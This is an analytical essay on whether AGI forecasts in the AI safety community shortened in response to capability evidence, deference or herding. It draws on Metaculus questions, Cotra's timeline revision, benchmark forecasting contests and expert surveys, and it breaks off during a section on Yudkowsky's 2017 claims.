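# Did shorter AGI timelines in the AI safety community follow capability evidence or precede it?

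## What a timeline is and how a change in one is recorded

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people can. The AI safety community, the people who work on the risks of advanced AI, has put a good deal of effort into estimating when AGI will arrive. It includes researchers, their funders, and people who write on two internet forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Since about 2017, its members have revised their estimates repeatedly, mostly towards earlier dates. They may have been responding to what new AI systems could do. The evidence may also have been available for some time before most of them revised their estimates, or they may have adopted short forecasts from one another with little new evidence.

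Comparing the dates of forecasts and model releases only partly shows whether forecasts followed capability evidence. Someone who shortened their timeline in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, may have anticipated GPT-4 from the trend in earlier models. They may have already used it, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and let outside testers try it before the release. Or they may have adopted the forecast of a friend they admire, who confidently said "2030". The dates would be the same in all three cases. A forecast that changes the week after a release is not much easier to interpret, because the forecaster may be reacting to the model or to other people's reactions.

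### Timelines, evidence and other people's opinions

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AGI, or some other stated milestone, arrives. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2060. The median date is the one by which the forecaster puts the chance at 50%, which is 2035 in this example.

People quote the median of a forecast because it is one number, but it leaves out a lot. Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines* and the discussion beneath it provide a good example. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI to transform the world very soon, yet his distribution puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on later dates. Someone else could share his median and disagree sharply with him about the next three years. A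 forecaster can also move probability around in the far tail without changing the median. Strictly, a shift is a change in the stated timeline between two dated forecasts of the same milestone, but most of the record shows only changes in the median.

Capability evidence means observations of what AI systems can do or how fast they improve. It can be public, such as a benchmark score in a published paper, or private, meaning known only inside a laboratory and to a few outsiders before publication. What a tester learned from using GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 was private evidence.

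Forecasters also draw on each other's forecasts. An independent impression is what someone would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, setting aside what others believe, as in "I worked through the trends myself and got 2035." Deference is moving towards another person's forecast because that person seems to know more. Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) gives "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" as an example of how to acknowledge it. Ajeya Cotra had written a long forecasting report in 2020 that many people in the community relied on. Deference can be sensible. Herding is moving towards others' forecasts by more than the information in them warrants. If five friends all say 2030 because they heard the same podcast, a sixth person who moves as though each had worked it out separately is herding. Clarke suspected that something close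 to this was happening on a large scale, with everyone's knowledge of timelines going back to perhaps ten people.

It is hard to separate persuasion from deference. In the comments under the post, Clarke said that accepting an argument does not count as deferring. Another commenter doubted that people can tell the difference. In that commenter's example, someone clever gives a timeline for AI along with technical reasons, and the listener believes the reasons persuaded them when they were really an excuse to adopt the number. Listeners also hear a filtered set of arguments, since people mostly pass on the ones that support their own view. A forecaster's sincere account of why they changed their timeline may therefore be wrong, which is a problem for anyone using the record.

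Few people who publish a timeline say whether it is their view without deference to others or their all-things-considered view. One commenter on *Broad timelines* did address this. They gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and said these figures were closer to a view without deference than to an all-things-considered one.

### Three kinds of record

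Dated statements by individuals are the most direct record of a change in timelines, because they can show the same person's view before and after it. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a number of them. On 17 August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. These estimates are specific enough to compare with a later statement. Elon Musk's entries are harder to compare. In May 2022 he named 2029 for AGI, and in November 2023 he gave three years for AI to surpass the smartest human. Neither statement includes a probability and the milestones differ, so it is hard to say whether his view changed. Individuals also choose when to publish, and a person who has just changed their mind has more reason to write a post than one who hasn't.

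In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine-learning researchers, a different population from the AI safety community. Their median date for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2059, or 37 years away. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, that was about eight years less than in the 2016 survey. Six years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date had moved by only about two years, from 2061 to 2059. A forecast given in years away gets shorter as time passes, even if the predicted date stays the same. The wording of the question also matters. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post on expert surveys, reports that the median expert assigns a 20% chance to full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

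Forecasting platforms provide the third record, a median that anyone can follow from day to day. Metaculus is the platform people quote most for AGI.

### How Metaculus arrives at its median

Metaculus is a website where anyone can sign up to forecast future events and receive scores when the outcomes are known. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it; Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. AI and effective altruism are among the site's main subjects. Its users therefore overlap with the safety community but are not the same group, so a Metaculus median is only a proxy for what that community thinks. Forecasters are generally unpaid, as a commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* remarked, although Metaculus pays prizes in some tournaments.

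The headline figure, the Community Prediction, is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders them from oldest to newest, and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that, on a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √*N* people have to forecast or revise to change the figure substantially, or about 41 people when there are 1,700 forecasters. The formula also implies that the newest 55 or so of 1,700 forecasts carry half the total weight.

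This makes the median quick to respond, which helps anyone looking for the effect of a release. It also means that a few dozen people, perhaps drawn in by the same news story, can move a median that appears to represent well over a thousand, without having changed their minds. In Metaculus's own worked example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, and none of them ever revises. The Community Prediction starts at 70% with the first two, drops to 60% when the third joins, and drops to 50% when the forecaster at 60% withdraws. A change in the median caused by a change in the group's membership is called a composition effect.

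Metaculus now withdraws stale forecasts automatically, by default after a tenth of a question's lifetime. Its question on weakly general AI opened in 2020 and closes in 2200, so the default period is eighteen years and the rule has not yet removed any forecasts. Old forecasts on this question have little influence because Metaculus gives them less weight.

Forecasters can also see the crowd's figure. Metaculus hides it when a question first opens, so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones, then shows it to everyone who hasn't switched it off. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus says it also encourages forecasters to post their reasoning and learn from each other. One forecaster admits in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* that they are slow to revise on topics they don't follow closely and tend to revise when a question reaches the front page, usually toward the crowd. That could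 be deference or herding. In *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, Charles Dillon found little sign of herding on Metaculus, though only on yes-or-no questions with horizons under a year.

### What the two AGI questions require

On 18 January 2020 the Metaculus user Anthony, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asked for the date of the first single system to pass four tests. A copy of the full text circulates as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). The system must:

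- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
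- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

A typical college-educated person should find all of this easy. Metaculus first called a system that could do it "an artificial general intelligence" and later changed the label to "weakly general".

The median combines forecasts from people who read the question's criteria literally and people who go by its title. Developers train large models on text from across the internet, which surely includes more than ten SAT exams, too many to meet the criteria. A literal reader might therefore barely change their forecast when a model aces the exam, because that forecast depends on whether anyone will bother to build a system that qualifies. A forecaster who goes by the title will treat the same result as a step towards AGI.

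Matthew Barnett opened the strong question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, seven months later, on 23 August 2020. A copy under the same title on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gives the criteria in full. The Turing test lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who are trying to identify the machine. The system must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt. It must also be able to direct a robot to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions.

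APPS came out in May 2021, nine months after the question opened, so the criteria changed after people had started forecasting. Movements in the first year of the series may partly reflect that change.

Neither question is about jobs. A system that could do all the world's office work but could not assemble a model car from a kit would not resolve the strong question. The choice of question greatly affects the forecast date. In late October 2025, the median was October 2027 for the weak question and June 2033 for the strong one.

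### When the milestone changes and the mind does not

This problem is greater for individuals, who can pick a new milestone every time they speak. One common milestone is the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, an AI that can do the programming work of the best engineers at a leading AI company, faster and more cheaply. Another is an AI that could replace people in 99% of today's fully remote jobs. Writers have used both as versions of AGI. On most views the coder comes first, since remote work also includes selling, managing and negotiating.

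Suppose a researcher expects the coder by 2029 and the 99% threshold by 2034, and neither estimate changes for a year. In January an interviewer asks about remote work and prints "AGI by 2034". In December a podcast host asks about coding, and the headline is "AGI by 2029". A chart of AGI forecasts would show this person's timeline shortening by five years. A chart can also miss a real change, when someone shortens every estimate but switches to a harder milestone, so the published date stays the same.

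More exact definitions help only to a point. In the comments on *Broad timelines*, Ord points out that a 99% threshold makes the forecast depend on the last 1% of jobs, some of which people may keep for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Ord prefers a vaguer milestone, the point at which AI causes civilisational change, because that is the one that matters for planning. This is reasonable for someone choosing what to work on, but it makes shifts in timelines harder to measure, since the forecaster's own sense of the milestone may drift between statements.

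### The releases

Each date below is when the developer first made the system or its results public. For o1 and o3, the table also gives the full release date.

| Date | System and developer | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | A language model picked up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, with no retraining |
| 29 March 2022 | Chinchilla, DeepMind | A smaller model trained on more text beat much larger ones for the same computing budget |
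| 4 April 2022 | PaLM, Google | Multi-step word problems and explanations of jokes from one very large language model |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL-E 2, OpenAI | Realistic, detailed images from a written description |
| 12 May 2022 | Gato, DeepMind | One network played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and controlled a robot arm |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT, OpenAI | A capable conversational model that anyone could use free of charge |
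| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4, OpenAI | High marks on professional exams, including a simulated bar exam |
| 12 September 2024 (preview); 5 December 2024 (full version) | o1, OpenAI | Accuracy in mathematics and coding rose with the time the model spent reasoning |
| 20 December 2024 (announced); 16 April 2025 (released) | o3, OpenAI | About a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, against roughly 2% for earlier models |
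| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, OpenAI | Quick answers and long reasoning combined in one product |
| April 2026 (restricted access) | Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Work with one researcher, published in July, that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures |
| In use by October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | An 1809 letter in cipher, decoded in six hours |
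| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic | One underlying model in two versions, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable |

Chinchilla, PaLM and DALL-E 2 appeared within nine days of each other, so the date of a forecast change in mid-April 2022 is not enough to attribute it to any one of them. The choice between announcement and release dates matters more for o3, because a forecaster who updated in February 2025 did so two months after OpenAI announced the model and two months before its public release.

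## The view that forecasts moved because AI systems improved

Many people with shorter timelines say they changed their minds because AI systems reached a certain level sooner than they had expected, which led them to conclude that AGI would come sooner too. In their view, it isn't suspicious that a whole community revised in the same direction, because everyone was watching the same systems and had underestimated them in the same way. They can point to forecasts written down before the results came in, and to at least one case where disappointing results led to a longer timeline.

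### A contest on hard benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from people on the prediction platform Hypermind. They had to predict the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. As Steinhardt explains in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the two most notable were MATH, a set of competition problems with no answers to choose from, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. These were the results after the first year:

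| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU scores were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The best MATH score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to reach 50% until 2025.

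The Hypermind forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $80 per person for each benchmark, and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and that forecast had neither problem. AI's 2022 score on the MATH benchmark was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

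The MATH result was partly luck. Nearly all of the improvement came from Google's Minerva, which raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Google published Minerva on the day the forecasts resolved. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Some forecasters learned from the first year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for 2023, and the actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, while Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. In a separate tournament that year, superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% in 2024, then raised their forecasts in a later round. One participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as "a warning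 to not underestimate future progress!" This is about the most direct evidence in the record that a result changed someone's forecast. Another participant did not forecast on the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

Steinhardt's own views had started to move before there were any results. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, but in 2021 the forecasters predicted scores above 50% by 2025. Their prediction, which he called "a big update for me", led him to expect faster progress. Systems reached that score a year later.

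### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Someone surprised by a benchmark score still has to decide what it implies about AGI, which is a much larger achievement. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made that judgment publicly. Her 2020 report estimated when "transformative AI" would arrive. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an AXRP podcast interview, she defined the term as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

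Cotra started from estimates of how much computation the human brain does and assumed a transformative model would be of comparable size. She then used scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate how much computation training would take. She projected when a developer could afford that computation as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

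In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) posted the change on the Effective Altruism Forum on 3 August 2022, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and now gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her odds for 2036 had roughly tripled, from 0.18 to 0.54. She noted that, to justify this increase, everything she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't.

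Cotra gave seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance. Only the fifth and sixth concern what AI systems had done. The fifth was that deep learning had kept improving with scale. She had already given a version of this an 80% probability in 2020, so two more years of improvement raised her confidence only modestly. The sixth was that progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had predicted. She thought this should carry some weight but was unsure how much, and said that she hadn't closely followed specific advances over those two years.

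The other five changed the model or its inputs:

- **A lower bar.** In 2020 she had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. She credited discussions with the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, among others.
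- **Less need for efficient learning.** She had thought a transformative model would have to master new skills quickly, and that training it to do so would be expensive because each practice task would take hours. She had seen little evidence that this training was getting cheaper, but decided that the first transformative models might not need the skill.
- **More weight on scaled-up language models.** Her 2020 scenario for training on short tasks had assumed an average of about 32 seconds of thought per task, against about one second for a language model. She now gave substantial weight to the one-second figure, which made training cheaper.
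- **Faster growth in research.** She had extrapolated trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment, and AI itself to speed up some of the research.
- **A corrected price.** Computation in 2020 had been nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed.

Cotra put the price correction last, but it was large. Her model assumed that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, so a correction of nearly tenfold equals about eight years of that trend. The effect on her median would have been smaller, since she also expected budgets to grow and algorithms to improve over the same years. Even so, part of a well-known shift towards shorter timelines came from correcting an input to her model.

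Cotra's list therefore supports this view less than people who cite it might expect. Still, evidence and rethinking are hard to separate completely. GPT-3 and the coding models that followed it probably made it easier to imagine scaled-up language models doing AI research, which is the subject of her first three reasons.

Some of the evidence also pointed toward longer timelines. Cotra saw Chinchilla, DeepMind's more efficient language model, as a reason for longer timelines because her forecast had fixed the size of the model in advance, and Chinchilla implied that a model of that size needed more training data than she had thought. A commenter objected that discovering a more efficient way to train could only bring AGI closer, since developers could still use the old method. Two people could therefore agree on what Chinchilla had done and still move their forecasts in opposite directions.

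Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later assessment of the model, found that Cotra's projections of spending and hardware prices had held up well, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed. Cotra wrote in 2020 that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her 2022 reasons for shortening her timelines included faster research in general, but she did not single out her estimate of algorithmic progress as the one to correct.

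### Surveys of AI researchers

If the safety community's forecasts moved in response to AI systems, forecasts outside it should have moved too. The best test is AI Impacts' series of surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the first three. The surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and included a similar question about all occupations.

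| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain the shift. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the full sample. Most respondents also weren't committed to a view about AGI. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so it is hard to believe that arguments on LessWrong changed all of their forecasts.

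The respondents could still have been reacting to the public mood. Two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI appeared in the same months, along with heavy news coverage. Forecasts for specific abilities also moved much less than the forecast for AI that could do everything. Of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. Some difference is natural, because most of those tasks were already less than ten years away. But a one-year change shortens a ten-year forecast by a tenth, while the expected time until AI could do everything fell by more than a third, from 38 years to 24.

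The earlier interval is harder for this view to explain. The median for all tasks barely moved between 2016 and the summer of 2022, even though GPT-3, PaLM and Gato came out in that period. Predictions for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey moved later. If researchers had simply been following the systems, their forecasts should have shortened at least somewhat in those six years. The 2023 figure also looks less new when compared with an older survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, based on answers that experts gave in 2012 and 2013. That survey had different respondents and a different definition, so the comparison is loose.

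The wording of a survey question affects forecasts as much as the year of the survey. In 2023, the forecasts for "all tasks" and "all occupations" were about 70 years apart, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing. The median was 17 years away among respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance, and 34 among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning the answers into one date requires choosing how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. These problems make 2047 an unreliable date for AGI, but they affect the change since 2022 less because the questions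 stayed the same.

Researchers' forecasts appear to have kept moving earlier. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) avoids the problem of changing membership by questioning the same people twice. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, and most people stayed within a point of their first answer.

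The same panel's AGI timelines remained long. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens before 2100, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. People can therefore watch the same AI systems as the safety community and revise their forecasts in the same direction, but still expect AGI decades later than the community does.

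### A disappointing release

Evidence should sometimes make timelines longer, and in August 2025 it did for Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. He had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, particularly on programming tasks that are easy to check. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he explained that such progress would have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August on the tasks used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours.

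Neither GPT-5, released that month, nor the other large models of 2025 had produced such a jump. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the long-run average of 210 days but not by enough. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

The second number changed less because steady progress at or above the trend made both a sudden leap and an imminent stall less likely. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double every 170 days, which put models that could reliably do month-long tasks about four years away. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would have required a doubling every 96 days. One reader asked whether he was inferring too much from a single model, since OpenAI may have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as impressive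 as possible.

Greenblatt changed direction again in 2026. He had expected progress that year to be a little slower than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that he now expected it to be a good deal faster. AI systems had become more useful for AI research than he had anticipated at their level of ability, which would speed up the work. His revisions are tied to particular measurements that a reader can check, although someone who was only following the community's mood could also have gone back and forth like this.

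### Eighteen months of forecasts that were mostly too slow

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own forecasts and those of several other groups against the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were the main exception. They were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18.

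Todd's own forecasts from August 2025 were more aggressive than most. He expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI systems reached 53% a year earlier. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

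The largest error was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

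Todd says he was unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for this, and his forecasts became more accurate, which is the pattern this view predicts.

"Almost everyone" is too strong. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, compared the survey's median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were also fairly close on two software benchmarks. They were somewhat low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60% against 72.6%), and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some respondents had an advantage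 on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. They still did better than Todd, who made his forecast about eight months later.

Economic forecasts held up better as well. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and so far they have been right. Someone whose definition of AGI depends on economic change, as Cotra's did, could therefore be badly wrong about FrontierMath and have much less reason to change their timeline.

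### Reasons written afterwards

The main objection to this view is that people usually explain a change of mind afterwards. Someone who shortened their timelines because their friends did will still look for respectable reasons, and can always cite a recent AI release. Cotra discussed this risk in her own case. She felt some pressure to revise her timelines too little, because a large revision would make her 2020 estimate look worse. She also felt pressure to revise them too much, because most of her social group already took short timelines for granted. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long, and very rarely that they were too short.

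A threshold written down before a release is better evidence than an explanation given after it, because the forecaster can't choose it to fit the result. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the MATH problems, and "super-impressed" by 80%. Minerva passed 50% the following summer, so readers can check his surprise against what he had already written. Greenblatt's case is weaker evidence because, although he had made the general argument for fast progress in an earlier post, he gave the eight-hour figure and his January probabilities retrospectively in the August post.

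It can be unclear whether a forecast's threshold has been met, even when it was set in advance. In January 2026 Cotra published predictions for the year, which she reviewed in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By early March, her forecast of the time horizon on software tasks had looked clearly too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI proved dozens of theorems, she decided that this prediction had failed too, but when she looked more closely she found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

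A threshold also doesn't determine how far a timeline should move once a system passes it. Steinhardt's remark about MATH shows that a score of 50% would impress him, but someone equally impressed could have moved their AGI forecast two years earlier or 15. To specify the change in advance, a forecaster would have to write something like "I give a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, and will raise it to 40% if the time horizon reaches eight hours by August and lower it to 15% if the horizon stays under three hours."

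## The view that the evidence was there earlier and most people moved late

Some people in the safety community agree that forecasts moved in response to new AI systems, but think they should have moved earlier. They argue that anyone who could see in 2020 that language models kept improving with scale had good reason to expect something like GPT-4, and should have learned little from its release in 2023. If they shortened their timelines a great deal after the release, they had not been using the evidence they already had.

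A good forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next change of mind, because if she could, she would change it now. Many people's AGI forecasts kept moving earlier for years, so on this view they had underused what they knew.

### How predictable a change of mind can be

The first step is too strong as stated. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, explains why in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). The essay is about the probability of an AI catastrophe, but its reasoning also applies to timelines. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect tomorrow's newspaper to make her more confident. She has a 99% chance of gaining one percentage point and a 1% chance of losing 99, so her expected change is zero, which is all that consistency requires.

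Carlsmith has a similar example about a future GPT-6 and the probability of catastrophe, which works equally well for AGI by 2040. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the next big model will be startlingly good. She will put AGI by 2040 at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't, so her probability today should be 42%. She then has an 80% chance of moving up by eight points and a 20% chance of moving down by 32. She would be making a mistake if she said 18% today because the startling model is hard to picture, then moved to 50% after using it.

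Carlsmith thinks people update late because they can know something in the abstract without it feeling real. He had followed the research on scaling and expected language models to improve fast, yet part of him was surprised when he first used the latest ones. In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation himself. A friend had told him months before that such things were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. This is a believable account of how people fail to use evidence, but it is only weak evidence about timelines, because Carlsmith says the new models were not very surprising given his explicit beliefs. The change was mostly in how worried he felt.

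He also says that a forecaster should never think it more than 50% likely that her probability will double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By this rule, Cotra's move from 15% to 35% in 2022 looks fairly ordinary, since a consistent forecaster at 15% could have given up to a 43% chance of someday reaching 35%. A move from 2% to 40% needs more explanation, because the limit there is 5%.

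The second step is also weaker than it seems. If a hundred people shorten their timelines after the same release, they are all reacting to one surprise, so their agreement is no more evidence of a mistake than one person's revision. A long run of revisions in the same direction by one person is better evidence, but it can happen without a mistake. One commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes someone who expects AI to stall below AGI. She should raise her probability of AGI a little each year that AI doesn't stall, and lower it a lot if it does. Another commenter cites economists' work on interest rates, where forecasters can err in the same direction for years while they learn about a slowly changing process.

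A third commenter disputes that the evidence was there. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, one run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Some people concluded that the trend had to break, and that unless AGI came before 2025, an AI winter (a period of little progress and funding) would follow. The doubling time was actually closer to six to ten months, and the scaling laws published in 2020 also proved inaccurate, because extra computing power helped more than they had implied. A careful reader of the public evidence between 2018 and 2021 could therefore have had long timelines, and would have learned something new when the corrections came.

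### Yudkowsky on Metaculus

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been the bluntest in accusing others of moving late. On 18 April 2022, after Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI had moved about five years earlier, he wrote on Twitter that being slightly better than others at weighing evidence means a lifetime of watching them update in "excruciatingly predictable directions that you jumped ahead of 6 years earlier". He wondered whether Metaculus would do better to forecast its own forecast three years ahead. After DeepMind announced Gato on 12 May and the forecast moved earlier again, Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't updated, and marvelled at the "strange inputs" other people needed "instead of the empty string", a programmer's term for no input. In 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar complaint about forecasters.

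Jotto999 (2022) quoted both remarks in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* to attack them, and the long argument in the comments includes some of the best evidence on the question. Daniel Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was being obnoxious but was right about Gato. It combined components that researchers had already published, so the Metaculus forecast should have moved earlier.

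David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, then explained that his forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and that he moved it to 2026 because of Gato. He had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build one system that both handled language and played games, since researchers might never find that combination exciting. Gato did both, so he had good reason to expect the question's odd criteria to be met sooner, though this had little to do with how close AGI was. He added that he tends to defer somewhat to the community. If many others reasoned as he did, Yudkowsky was mocking them for a change that made sense.

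### The scare of 2017

Zack Davis, another commenter, suggested that "6 years earlier" referred to March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In Davis's reading, Yudkowsky was saying that he had concluded then that deep learning works, while Metaculus forecasters needed DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato to reach the same conclusion.

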